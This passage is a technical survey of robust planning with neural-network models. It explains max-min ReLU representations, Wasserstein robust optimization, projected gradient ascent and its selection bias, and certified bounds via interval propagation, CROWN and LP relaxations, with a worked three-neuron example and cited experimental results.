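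Some recent work restricts the uncertainty set instead of the harm. A partially input-convex network s assigns a score to each z in a given context, and Z contains every z whose score is at most a threshold τ. This set is convex, so if the harm is linear in z, the planner can dualize as before. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) tests one such method, in which Yeh and colleagues train the network through the dual linear program so that the set's shape suits the decision. On energy data, the learned sets were unbounded until the score included an extra term that grows with the size of z. *Seeing through Uncertainty* (2025), which uses the same kind of set for robot navigation, likewise warns that the inner maximization may be infeasible or unbounded.

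### Why repeated application breaks concavity

Planning several steps ahead means feeding a model's output back in as its next input, which can destroy concavity. For example, the network G(s) = 1 − |s|, where |s| is ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), is concave. Applying it twice gives 1 at s = −1 and s = 1, but 0 at s = 0. The value at 0 lies below the line joining the other two, so G(G(s)) is not concave.

The composition of two concave functions is guaranteed to be concave only if the outer one never decreases. For convex networks, *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) correspondingly requires nonnegative weights on the inputs as well as between layers. Raising an input then never lowers the output, which excludes even a neuron such as ReLU(x − z), whose output falls as z rises. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally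 Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that adapting these networks to several steps makes them less expressive.

Researchers have nevertheless used such models to control heating and cooling in buildings. *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026) describes recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) with predictions that are convex in the whole sequence of control actions, so choosing the actions is a convex problem. For robust control, the predictions should ideally also be concave in the disturbances. The composition rules can guarantee both properties only if the model is both convex and concave in the state it passes forward, and therefore linear in it.

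### A maximum of concave pieces

Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, keep the full range of ReLU functions and change how the planner writes them down. They prove that every ReLU network equals a minimum of maxima of linear functions (with constants). They look for the smallest output, so for a harm to be maximized the signs reverse:

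f(z) = max over i of {min over j of (aᵢⱼᵀz + bᵢⱼ)}.

For each i, the inner minimum is a concave function. The worst case of f over Z is the largest of these functions' worst cases, and duality applies to each one separately.

Anderson and colleagues combine them into a single convex problem. They choose a probability distribution over Z instead of a single z, which doesn't change the optimum because an average harm never exceeds the largest harm. They then show that a distribution with one point for each concave piece is enough. If Z is convex and bounded and a mild regularity condition holds, the solution gives the exact worst case and a z that attains it.

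The three-neuron example is easy to convert. The sum of its two positive terms is the largest of 0, x − z, 4(x + z − 1) and 5x + 3z − 4, depending on which neurons are active. Subtracting ReLU(z) is the same as adding min(0, −z). So f is the maximum of four functions, each concave in z, whose worst cases over Z are

0, 1 + x, 4x − 1 and 5x − 2.

Requiring all four to be at most 1.8 gives x ≤ 0.7, which is the exact answer. The planner no longer needs to notice that the graph is valley-shaped.

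The number of concave pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Two neurons with positive weights produced four pieces, and 50 such neurons in one layer could produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, before the planner removes redundant ones. The hardness results also mean that no polynomial-time method can convert every network to this form unless P = NP.

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) measured how many linear regions small generated networks have. The largest count was 1,852, for a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons each. Deeper networks with five neurons per layer had at most 446. These counts are far below the theoretical limits, but converting the regions to max-min form relies on a further property of the regions. According to *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026), counting the pairs of regions that lack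 this property can take up to 2m³ linear programs for m regions, or about 13 billion for 1,852 regions.

Anderson and colleagues avoid conversion by training models in their form, with the number of pieces fixed in advance. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) had already studied a similar architecture, the two-level lattice network. In Anderson and colleagues' first experiment, a model with 10 groups of 10 linear functions learned to drive a simulated car toward an intersection that another car was approaching. They proved that the model brakes in every state within a four-dimensional box of positions and speeds. The proof covers only the braking command, so it does not rule out a collision.

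Anderson and colleagues' second experiment used a max-min model with 15 groups of 15 to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s when an adversary can alter every pixel slightly. Certifying one image took 0.48 seconds on average, while the verifier α,β-CROWN took 3.67 seconds for an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons and similar accuracy on unaltered images. The max-min model was also certified against larger alterations. But they trained the two models against attacks of different sizes, and they left a fuller comparison of expressiveness to future work. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small two-class task, but it is little evidence that it would work for a world model with many interacting unknowns.

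Anderson's (2024) dissertation, *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, also describes a way to soften the convexity restriction. A fixed feature map first transforms the input, for example from z to (z, |z|), and a convex network then acts on the features. With reversed signs, a concave network could represent a valley such as |z| exactly, because |z| is one of its inputs. The certificate uses a limit on how fast the features change with z and the fact that a concave function never rises above its tangent plane. It requires only a closed-form calculation, but the upper bound may be loose.

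### A penalty on moving z

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses distributionally robust optimization. The planner estimates a probability distribution P₀ for z, usually from past observations, and limits the average harm under every distribution close to P₀. This is weaker than limiting the harm for every z, because the average can be acceptable even if a rare value of z causes a disaster.

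Sinha and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to turn it into the other. If moving from z₀ to z costs ½‖z − z₀‖², the largest average harm over all distributions within distance ρ of P₀ equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + average over z₀ of ψ_γ(x, z₀)},

where ψ_γ(x, z₀) = max over z of {f(x, z) − (γ/2)‖z − z₀‖²}.

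This duality holds for any continuous f. The average harm is linear in the probabilities whatever the shape of f, so the planner can dualize over distributions without requiring f to be concave in z. Evaluating ψ_γ still requires maximizing over z, which is as hard as before for a general network.

A large enough penalty makes f minus the penalty easy to maximize over z. Suppose the slope of f changes by at most L per unit of z. Subtracting the penalty lowers the slope by γ per unit, so when γ is greater than L, the difference is strongly concave. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

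A large γ also keeps the adversary close to z₀. At the peak of the penalized objective, the slope of f equals γ times the distance moved, so when γ is at least L, the planner considers points no further from z₀ than the steepest slope of f divided by L. For example, if f(z) = sin z and z₀ = 0, then L = 1. With γ = 1, the peak is at z = 0.74, whereas the harm is greatest at z = 1.57. The resulting bound is exact when ρ = 0.27, which is just enough to reach z = 0.74. The bound remains valid for larger ρ, but at ρ = 1.23, just enough to reach the true maximum of 1, the bound is 1.63.

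No γ is large enough for a general ReLU network, because the network's slope jumps at kinks. These jumps make L infinite, and subtracting a smooth curve cannot remove an upward kink. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activation functions such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a curve.

They tested the method by training an ELU network to recognize handwritten digits, so the decision x was the network's weights and z was the image. All the training methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images, and theirs took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. With the γ they used, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the remaining 2%, gradient ascent might have stopped at a local peak and returned only a lower bound.

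The full guarantee also includes an error term because the sample is finite. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses. Their method matched or beat the alternatives against imperceptible changes to the images but did worse against large changes, where γ must be small and the method "becomes a heuristic".

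## Searching for the worst case by gradient ascent and local search

Without a restricted architecture or a heavy penalty on moving z, the inner maximization can have many separate peaks. A planner can climb one of them and use the harm at the top as an estimate of the worst case. Climbing requires only the values and gradients of f, so it works on networks of almost any size. The estimate is always a lower bound on φ(x).

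### Projected gradient ascent

The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which machine-learning researchers usually call PGD (the D stands for "descent", on the negative of the harm). For a fixed decision x, it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point z in Z, such as the nominal value or a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to z, which is the list of slopes, one for each unknown.
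3. Move z a short distance in the direction of the gradient.
4. If the new point lies outside Z, replace it with the nearest point of Z, called its projection. For a box, this means cutting each unknown back to the end of its range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from other points and keep the largest harm found.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to image classifiers. The decision x is the network's weights, z is a change to the pixels, and the harm is the classifier's error. The search uses only the sign of each slope, so every pixel moves by the same amount at each step. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

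In the three-neuron example at x = 0.7, the slope at z = 0 is −1. With a step size of 0.4, the ascent moves from z = 0 to −0.4, −0.8 and then −1.2, which the projection brings back to −1. The harm rises from 0.7 to 1.1, 1.5 and finally 1.7. No small move from z = −1 increases the harm, so the search stops. The true worst case is 1.8, at the other end of the interval.

### Changing the decision

To choose x, the planner alternates between searching for a harmful z and taking a step in x with that z held fixed. If the goal is to minimize harm, the step moves x in a direction that lowers f. If the goal is to reduce cost, the planner moves towards cheaper decisions as long as the harm the search finds stays within the limit c.

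Suppose the planner in the example always starts the search from z = 0. For any x strictly between 0 and 1, the ascent moves left until it reaches z = −1 and returns a harm of 1 + x. The planner then judges x by its harm at z = −1, as did the tester who checked only that point, and accepts x = 0.8, where the true worst harm is 2.2.

Danskin's theorem (1967) explains when the step in x is correct. Suppose Z is closed and bounded, and f has a gradient in x that varies continuously with x and z. Let Z*(x) be the set of all global maximizers, the values of z that attain the worst case for x. Then the rate at which φ changes as x moves in a direction h is

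φ′(x; h) = max over z in Z*(x) of hᵀ∇ₓf(x, z).

If there is only one global maximizer z*, this simplifies to ∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, z*). The worst z may change with x, but the planner can ignore that change when computing the gradient.

A local maximizer may give the wrong gradient. At x = 0.8 in the example, the search stops at z = −1, where the harm increases with x at a rate of 1. At the true worst case, z = 1, the harm increases at a rate of 4. In other problems, even the direction can be wrong. If one peak has height 2 − x and another has height 1 + 2x, a planner who finds only the first will keep increasing x, even though this makes the true worst case worse once x exceeds 1/3. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading when the inner solution is substantially suboptimal, and notes that people generally stop the inner search early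 anyway.

Mądry and colleagues recognized that their search finds only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set S′ around it, so the step in x still reduces the harm an adversary confined to S′ can do. This is a reason to expect progress against the z already found, but the planner needs protection against all of Z.

Even a true global maximizer can give a bad step if it is tied with others. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that moving against the gradient at any global maximizer reduces φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. But φ can rise in both directions when another maximizer's gradient points in a different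 direction.

A simple case is f(x, z) = x₁ + 2zx₂ with z between −1 and 1, so φ(x) = x₁ + 2|x₂|. At x = (0, 0) every z is a maximizer. The gradient at z = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of size t against it leads to (−t, −2t). This raises φ from 0 to 3t, however small t is. The average of the gradients at z = 1 and z = −1 is (1, 0), and a step against it reduces φ.

Danskin's Descent Direction, a method from Latorre and colleagues, is similar. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as looking for the best weighted combination of the gradients at several harmful points. Ties matter because minimizing a maximum often leads to a decision where two or more values of z are equally bad. Latorre and colleagues report faster gains early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a common rescaling of each layer's values).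 Ordinary PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalization, a result they say current theory cannot explain.

### Local search on a simulator

A simulator may not provide gradients. The planner can estimate them by changing one unknown at a time and rerunning the simulator, but with 30 unknowns this takes 31 runs per step. Twenty restarts of 40 steps each would take 24,800 runs to examine a single decision.

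*Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems* (Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo, 2010) develops a local search for such problems. In the basic form, the machine carries out x + z instead of the chosen design x, where the length of z is at most some Γ. The designs it might carry out are those within distance Γ of x, called the neighbours of x.

The method first runs several ascents in the neighbourhood of the current design x and records the designs they visit. It keeps the neighbours whose harm is close to the highest found, then looks for a direction d that points away from all of them. This means dᵀzᵢ < 0 for every i, where zᵢ is the displacement from x to the i-th harmful neighbour. Finding such a d is a small convex problem, however irregular the simulator is. The planner moves x along d until the harmful neighbours are more than Γ away, then explores again.

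For example, let Γ = 1 and suppose the worst neighbours of x = (0, 0) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction (−1, −1) points away from both. Both are at distance 1, so even a small move in that direction leaves them more than Γ away. If harmful neighbours surround x, no direction leads away from all of them and the search stops.

At that point x is only locally robust, since a much better design may exist further away. It may not even be locally robust if the exploration missed a harmful neighbour. *Nonconvex Robust Optimization* presents a related technique that also handles constraints, which the decision must satisfy under every perturbation. Marousi and Charitopoulos (2025) review such methods in *Global and Robust Optimisation for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* and note that a local robust solution may not suffice in some applications.

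Engineers also use falsification tools, which search for an input that makes a simulated system break a requirement. The tool expresses the requirement as a margin, such as c − f(x, z), and looks for a z that makes it negative. If the requirement must hold throughout a simulated journey, the margin is its smallest value during the journey. Black-box tools need only the margin from each run, so they can use random trials or evolutionary search, which alters the most harmful inputs found so far and keeps the changes that do more harm. A successful search produces a z that an engineer can replay and study.

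### Why the planner tends to choose decisions where the search fails

Even at a fixed decision x, a search can miss the worst case because it takes too few steps or starts in the wrong place. Choosing x based on the search results adds a separate problem, because it favours decisions for which the search falls furthest short of the true worst case.

In the example, ascent from z = 0 finds the exact worst case for every x up to 2/3. It wrongly passes a decision only when x is greater than 0.7 and at most 0.8, which is a tenth of the range. In a test on random decisions, the search would therefore be correct 90% of the time. But the planner picks the largest x that passes, so it always picks 0.8, which should have failed.

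The same thing can happen whenever the error depends on x. Let s(x) be the harm reported by the search and e(x) = φ(x) − s(x) its error, which is never negative. A planner who minimizes s(x) is minimizing φ(x) − e(x), so a large search error improves a decision's score just as much as a genuine reduction in harm. If x̂ minimizes s and x* minimizes φ, then

s(x̂) ≤ s(x*) ≤ φ(x*) ≤ φ(x̂).

The planner therefore reports a worst case no higher than the best achievable one, but faces a true worst case at least that high.

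How much this matters depends on how many options the planner has. If the search underestimated every decision's harm by the same amount, the errors would not change how the decisions rank. With only five candidate designs, perhaps none has an unusually large error. A planner choosing a neural network's weights has far more options, and a gradient method can gradually move towards those with large errors without anyone intending it.

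Random starting points reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the example, an ascent with small steps reaches z = 1 only if it starts to the right of 1 − x, which has probability x/2. Suppose the planner tests ten unsafe decisions, x = 0.71, 0.72, ..., 0.80, with three random starts for each. The search detects each unsafe decision with a probability of 73% to 78%, but the probability that at least one passes is 94%, and the planner will choose the largest one that passes. With ten starts per decision, the search misses each one about 1% of the time, and the probability that at least one passes falls to 9%.

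### Evidence from trained networks

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) tested whether tuning a network against one search makes it robust to another. They used LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 brightness levels out of 255. The baseline search used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimization algorithm, while theirs solved a linear program over the region around each image where every neuron stays in the same state.

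For the original network, the baseline found a harmful change for 1.32% of test images, while the linear program found one for 7.15%. A one-step gradient method found a harmful change for one image out of 10,000. All three methods examined the same network, so these differences show how weak a search can be with the decision held fixed.

Bastani and colleagues then trained the network further on harmful images found by the baseline. After two rounds, the failure rate measured by the baseline had fallen by a quarter, to 0.99%, but the rate measured by the linear program had barely changed, at 6.97%. Training on images from the linear program reduced the linear program's rate to 5.03% and the baseline's to 1.12%. The pattern fits selection, although the numbers are small. The linear program is also a restricted search, so the true failure rates could be higher.

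Mądry and colleagues found a much larger effect on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The one-step attack they tested computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, here 8 brightness levels. They trained the same architecture in three ways and measured its accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. The results below are for the wider of their two networks.

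| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step ascent | Difference between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 29.2 points |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 95.1 points |
| Against 7-step ascent | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 10.3 points |

The first row shows the error of a weak search on a network not trained against it. In the second row, training favoured weights that did well against the one-step attack, and the difference more than tripled. The network had learned to defeat this particular search without becoming robust, and it classified the attacked images more accurately than the unaltered ones.

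Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) studied this kind of collapse, called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained against a one-step attack can appear to become steadily more robust, then suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, and a planner who monitors only the one-step attack won't notice the loss.

These experiments only compare searches with each other, so they cannot show how far the stronger search falls short of the true worst case. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) measured that gap for small neural networks that predict how much each power station should generate. Every electrical load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The study found the largest violation of the generator limits among 100,000 sampled combinations of loads, then used mixed-integer programming to compute the worst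 case over the whole range. The table gives averages over five trained networks for four of the study's seven grids.

| Grid | Uncertain loads | Largest violation among the samples | Computed worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 3 | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.1 |
| 39 buses | 21 | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 5.2 |
| 118 buses | 99 | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 |
| 300 buses | 199 | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 7.7 |

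Some gaps were larger than the "up to one order of magnitude" stated in the abstract. For power-line limits on the 118-bus grid, the largest violation in the samples was 15.6 MW, while the computed worst case was 510.8 MW, almost 33 times as large. For the distance between predicted and optimal generation, the largest ratio was 37.9.

This is evidence about weak search, since Venzke and colleagues trained the networks for average accuracy and did not select them for a small maximum violation. Gradient ascent would probably have found larger violations than their random samples did, because the worst cases lay at the boundary of the permitted loads. Projected ascent often ends up there, while random samples in 99 dimensions rarely have many loads near their limits. To save time, Venzke and colleagues also fixed 56.5% of the neurons in the state they had on every sample, so the proof of the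 computed values is complete only if no permitted combination of loads switches those neurons.

They also found that training the network on a wider range of loads than it will face is a partial remedy. On three grids, cutting 8 percentage points from both ends of each load's range reduced every worst case they measured to less than a fifth of its original value.

### The case for searching anyway

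Gradient ascent takes little enough computation to run at every step of the outer problem, and it can expose errors that average-case testing would miss. The planner can also use a harmful z found for one decision to constrain later ones. If one restart in the example finds z = 1, the planner can add the constraint 4x − 1 ≤ 1.8 and arrive at the correct answer, x = 0.7.

Training against a strong search can also produce a network that is much harder to defeat than one trained against a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against 40-step gradient ascent, and it had 93.2% accuracy against that attack from a single start. Using 100 steps and 20 restarts, which takes about 50 times as much computation, reduced accuracy only to 89.3%. They also ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the resulting losses were close together, with no outliers. *Adversarial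 Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training, even though Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply.

This is good evidence that gradient methods will not easily find anything much worse, but it doesn't show that nothing worse exists. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. Many restarts can give similar results and still all miss the same narrow peak.

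How much restarts help depends on the size of the region from which an ascent reaches the worst case. For x = 0.8 in the example, this region is 40% of Z, so ten random starts all miss it with probability 0.6%. But if there are 30 unknowns and each must start in a particular 40% of its range, the region is only about a trillionth of Z, and even 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it.

Using several kinds of attack helps if they fail at different decisions. For example, a search that only compares values of f can make progress where the gradient is zero and every purely gradient-based attack would stop. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, none of the alternatives to their main attack reduced accuracy below 92.7%, so they added nothing to the 100-step version of that attack with 20 restarts. But many of those alternatives also relied on gradients and may have failed on the same inputs.

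Checking the final decision separately addresses selection more directly. The inequalities above imply that x̂ is worse than the best possible decision by at most e(x̂), so only the search error at the final decision matters. The planner can use a quick search while optimizing, then run one that uses more compute on x̂. The final search must differ from the earlier one, because repeating the same search from the same starting points would produce the same error. It can still miss the worst case, but its errors did not influence the choice of x̂.

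This protection weakens if the planner keeps revising x̂ until it passes, because the final search then becomes part of the selection process. A test set loses its value in the same way when researchers choose models by their scores on it. A sound upper bound does not have this weakness, because its proof holds however many candidates the planner has tried.

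## Guaranteed upper bounds from bound propagation

Bound propagation works with ranges of values instead of single points, so it covers all of Z, whereas an adversarial search always leaves some values of z untried. It starts from Z and computes, layer by layer, limits on each neuron that hold for every z in the set. The limit on the output is a sound upper bound on φ(x). This bound usually exceeds the true worst case by an amount called the relaxation gap.

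### Intervals

The simplest version gives every neuron a lowest and a highest value. Suppose a neuron receives the sum

s = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where each hᵢ lies between known limits. The sum is largest when every hᵢ with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every hᵢ with a negative weight is at the bottom. It is smallest in the opposite case. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to these two extremes gives the range of the neuron's output, which the next layer uses in turn. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

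In the running example, x − z is at most 1 + x, so the first term, ReLU(x − z), is too. The sum x + z − 1 is at most x, so the second term is at most 4x. The third term, −ReLU(z), is at most 0. Adding these gives

φ(x) ≤ 1 + 5x,

which stays within the limit of 1.8 only up to x = 0.16. The true limit is 0.7.

The bound is loose because interval propagation ignores the fact that the neurons share the same z.

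The error can compound with depth. For example, each layer of a network might turn s into 2|s| − 1, using the two neurons ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). If s starts between −1 and 1, it stays there through any number of layers. The two neurons are never positive at the same time, but interval propagation allows both to equal 1, so its upper bound on s is 3 after one layer and 2,047 after ten.

### Two lines for each neuron

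Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on z. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a neuron's sum s. If l is at least 0, the output is simply s, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron can switch, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

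αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the kink at 0. The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The new expression is never below the output.
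3. Write the sums s in terms of the neurons in the layer before, and collect the terms that belong to the same neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only z is left, so that f(x, z) ≤ aᵀz + d for every z in Z.
5. Maximize this linear function over Z.

The last step has a closed form if Z is a box. If each zᵢ can be at most rᵢ away from a midpoint mᵢ, the maximum is

aᵀm + d + |a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ,

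since each unknown goes to whichever end of its range raises the total.

Collecting terms in step 3 lets opposite effects cancel. In the network that computes 2|s| − 1, the upper lines for the two neurons are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. They add up to 1, so the upper limit is 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct at every depth.

The lines depend on the limits l and u, so the verifier first computes these by treating each neuron in turn as the output, beginning with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work is proportional to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, with tangents and chords as the lines.

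### The running example with linear bounds

For ReLU(x − z), the limits are l = x − 1 and u = x + 1, and the upper line is (1 + x)(1 − z)/2. For 4 ReLU(x + z − 1), the limits on the sum are x − 2 and x, and the upper line, multiplied by 4, is 2x(1 + z). The third neuron has a negative weight, so it needs a lower line, which gives −ReLU(z) ≤ −αz. The total is

f(x, z) ≤ (1 + 5x)/2 + ((3x − 1)/2 − α)z.

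A linear function is largest at an end of the interval, so

φ(x) ≤ max(1 + x + α, 4x − α).

The earlier method, which replaced only the network's concave part with a line, gave the same formula. Also replacing the convex part does not loosen the bound here, because the upper lines touch the two ReLUs at z = −1 and z = 1.

| Method | Upper bound on the worst case | Largest x it certifies |
|---|---|---|
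| Intervals | 1 + 5x | 0.16 |
| Lines with α = 1 | max(2 + x, 4x − 1) | none |
| Lines with α = 0.5 | max(1.5 + x, 4x − 0.5) | 0.30 |
| Lines with α = 0 | max(1 + x, 4x) | 0.45 |
| Lines with the best α (0.28 at x = 0.52) | (1 + 5x)/2 for x above 1/3 | 0.52 |
| Exact worst case | max(1 + x, 4x − 1) | 0.70 |

CROWN's standard rule sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, z ranges from −1 to 1, so every slope leaves the same area and the rule sets α = 1. The resulting bound is at least 2 even for x = 0, so the planner can't certify any decision. Interval bounds do better in this example. Both kinds of bound are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the smaller one.

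The rule works well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the same slope (0.5 in the example). On two large image classifiers, their rule certified the classifiers against image changes 19% to 26% larger, but took up to roughly twice as long.

### Optimizing the slopes

Minimizing the area treats each neuron separately, but only the bound on the output matters to the planner. α-CROWN, the method in *Fast and Complete* (2020), therefore uses a gradient method to adjust the slopes and lower that bound.

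At x = 0.52 in the example, α = 0 gives a bound of 2.08, which comes from the term 4x − α. Raising α lowers this term and raises the other term, 1 + x + α. The two are equal at α = 0.28, where the bound is 1.8. A gradient method that stopped early, at α = 0.2, would return 1.88, which is too high to certify the decision but is still a correct upper bound.

The planner can also choose x and α together. Requiring 1 + x + α ≤ 1.8 and 4x − α ≤ 1.8 gives a small linear program whose solution is x = 0.52 and α = 0.28. These two constraints are a safe approximation. In a larger network, l and u also change with x, which generally makes the joint problem nonconvex, but the planner can still take gradient steps in x and recompute the bound after each one.

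### Beyond simple stacks of layers

Early implementations of linear bounds were each written for one type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction with a software library, auto_LiRPA. The library treats a model as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation, such as an addition or a ReLU, and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. The user supplies the model as ordinary code, and the library works backwards through the graph to compute bounds. Xu and colleagues prove that these bounds are sound as long as each operation has valid linear bounds.

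Models of physical systems often multiply two variables, an operation that ReLU networks don't contain. If p lies between 0 and 1 and q between 1 and 2, the product pq is at most p + q − 1 and also at most 2p, so either expression can serve as the upper bound.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs to combine a controller, a model of the system it controls and the condition to verify. The tool supports operations such as division, exponentials and trigonometric functions. A planner could therefore bound a simulator the same way if the simulator's code used only supported operations, though the bounds might be loose. The uncertainty can also enter at any node of the graph. For example, Xu and colleagues bound the effect of changing a network's weights, which would let a planner include some uncertainty about the world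 model itself in Z.

### The linear program behind the bounds

These bounds are closely related to the dual certificates that made linear robust problems easy. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start by turning the inner maximization into a linear program. They keep z and the value h of every neuron as variables, but replace each equation h = ReLU(s) with three inequalities:

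h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, (u − l)h ≤ u(s − l).

For a neuron that can switch, the pairs (s, h) that satisfy these inequalities form a triangle. Its lower two sides are the ReLU and its third is CROWN's upper line. The network's actual values always satisfy the inequalities, so the program is a relaxation, meaning an easier problem whose maximum is never below the original maximum, φ(x).

Solving this program directly is slow because it has a variable for every neuron. Wong and Kolter show that its dual has the form of a backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients. The dual's only free variables are numbers α between 0 and 1, one for each neuron that can switch. By weak duality, any values of α in this range give a valid bound. They set α = u/(u − l), which avoids optimization and would certify decisions up to 0.30 in the example.

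The slopes therefore play the same role as the vector w in the linear case, and anyone can check the certificate by repeating the backward pass. However, the best w gives the exact worst case for a linear constraint, while the best slopes here give only the maximum of the relaxed problem.

At x = 0.7, the maximum of the linear program is 2.25, which is 0.45 above the true worst case. The solver reaches it at z = 0 by giving the three neurons the values 0.85, 0.35 and 0. The network's real values at z = 0 are 0.7, 0 and 0, and the harm is 0.7. Each neuron's triangle allows the value the solver chose for it, but no z produces all three values together.

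### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this linear program sets a limit for a whole family of methods. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u, so any method that puts a convex enclosure around each neuron separately, as a function of its own sum, must allow everything the triangle allows. The best such a method can do is solve the linear program with the tightest l and u that the same relaxation can provide. The paper calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and in the example it is at x = 0.52.

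They also prove that, for ReLU and several other common activation functions, taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact activation equations, gives the same bound.

To see whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies under some permitted change to the pixels. Gradient ascent gives a lower bound on this error. Mixed-integer programming would give the exact value, but it was limited to one hour per image and often didn't finish, so its result is a range.

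| How they trained the network | Largest pixel change | Gradient ascent | Mixed-integer programming | Upper bound, linear program | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against gradient ascent | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To lower Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

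For the first two networks, solving the program exactly lowered the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but left it at least 17 points above the upper bound from mixed-integer programming. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation, not from the shortcuts that make bound propagation fast. In the third row, the gap is under 3 points. Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not be a problem if the network can be trained to have tight bounds.

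### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can get past the barrier by using facts about several neurons at once. In the example, the second and third neurons both switch on as z rises, so the harm from one comes with a reduction from the other. Let h₂ and h₃ be their values. For x of at least 1/4, every z in Z satisfies

4h₂ − h₃ ≤ (4x − 1)(1 + z)/2.

The right-hand side is the straight line between the values of 4h₂ − h₃ at z = −1 and z = 1. Adding the upper line for the first neuron gives a bound of max(1 + x, 4x − 1), which is the exact worst case. One extra inequality raises the largest certified action from 0.52 to 0.7.

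A cutting-plane method finds such inequalities as it needs them. It solves the linear program, looks for a valid inequality that the solution violates, adds that inequality and solves again. At x = 0.7, the first solution has h₂ = 0.35, h₃ = 0 and z = 0. These values make the left-hand side of the new inequality 1.4 and the right-hand side 0.9, so adding the inequality rules this solution out. In a larger network, it is hard to know which groups of neurons to check, because a layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

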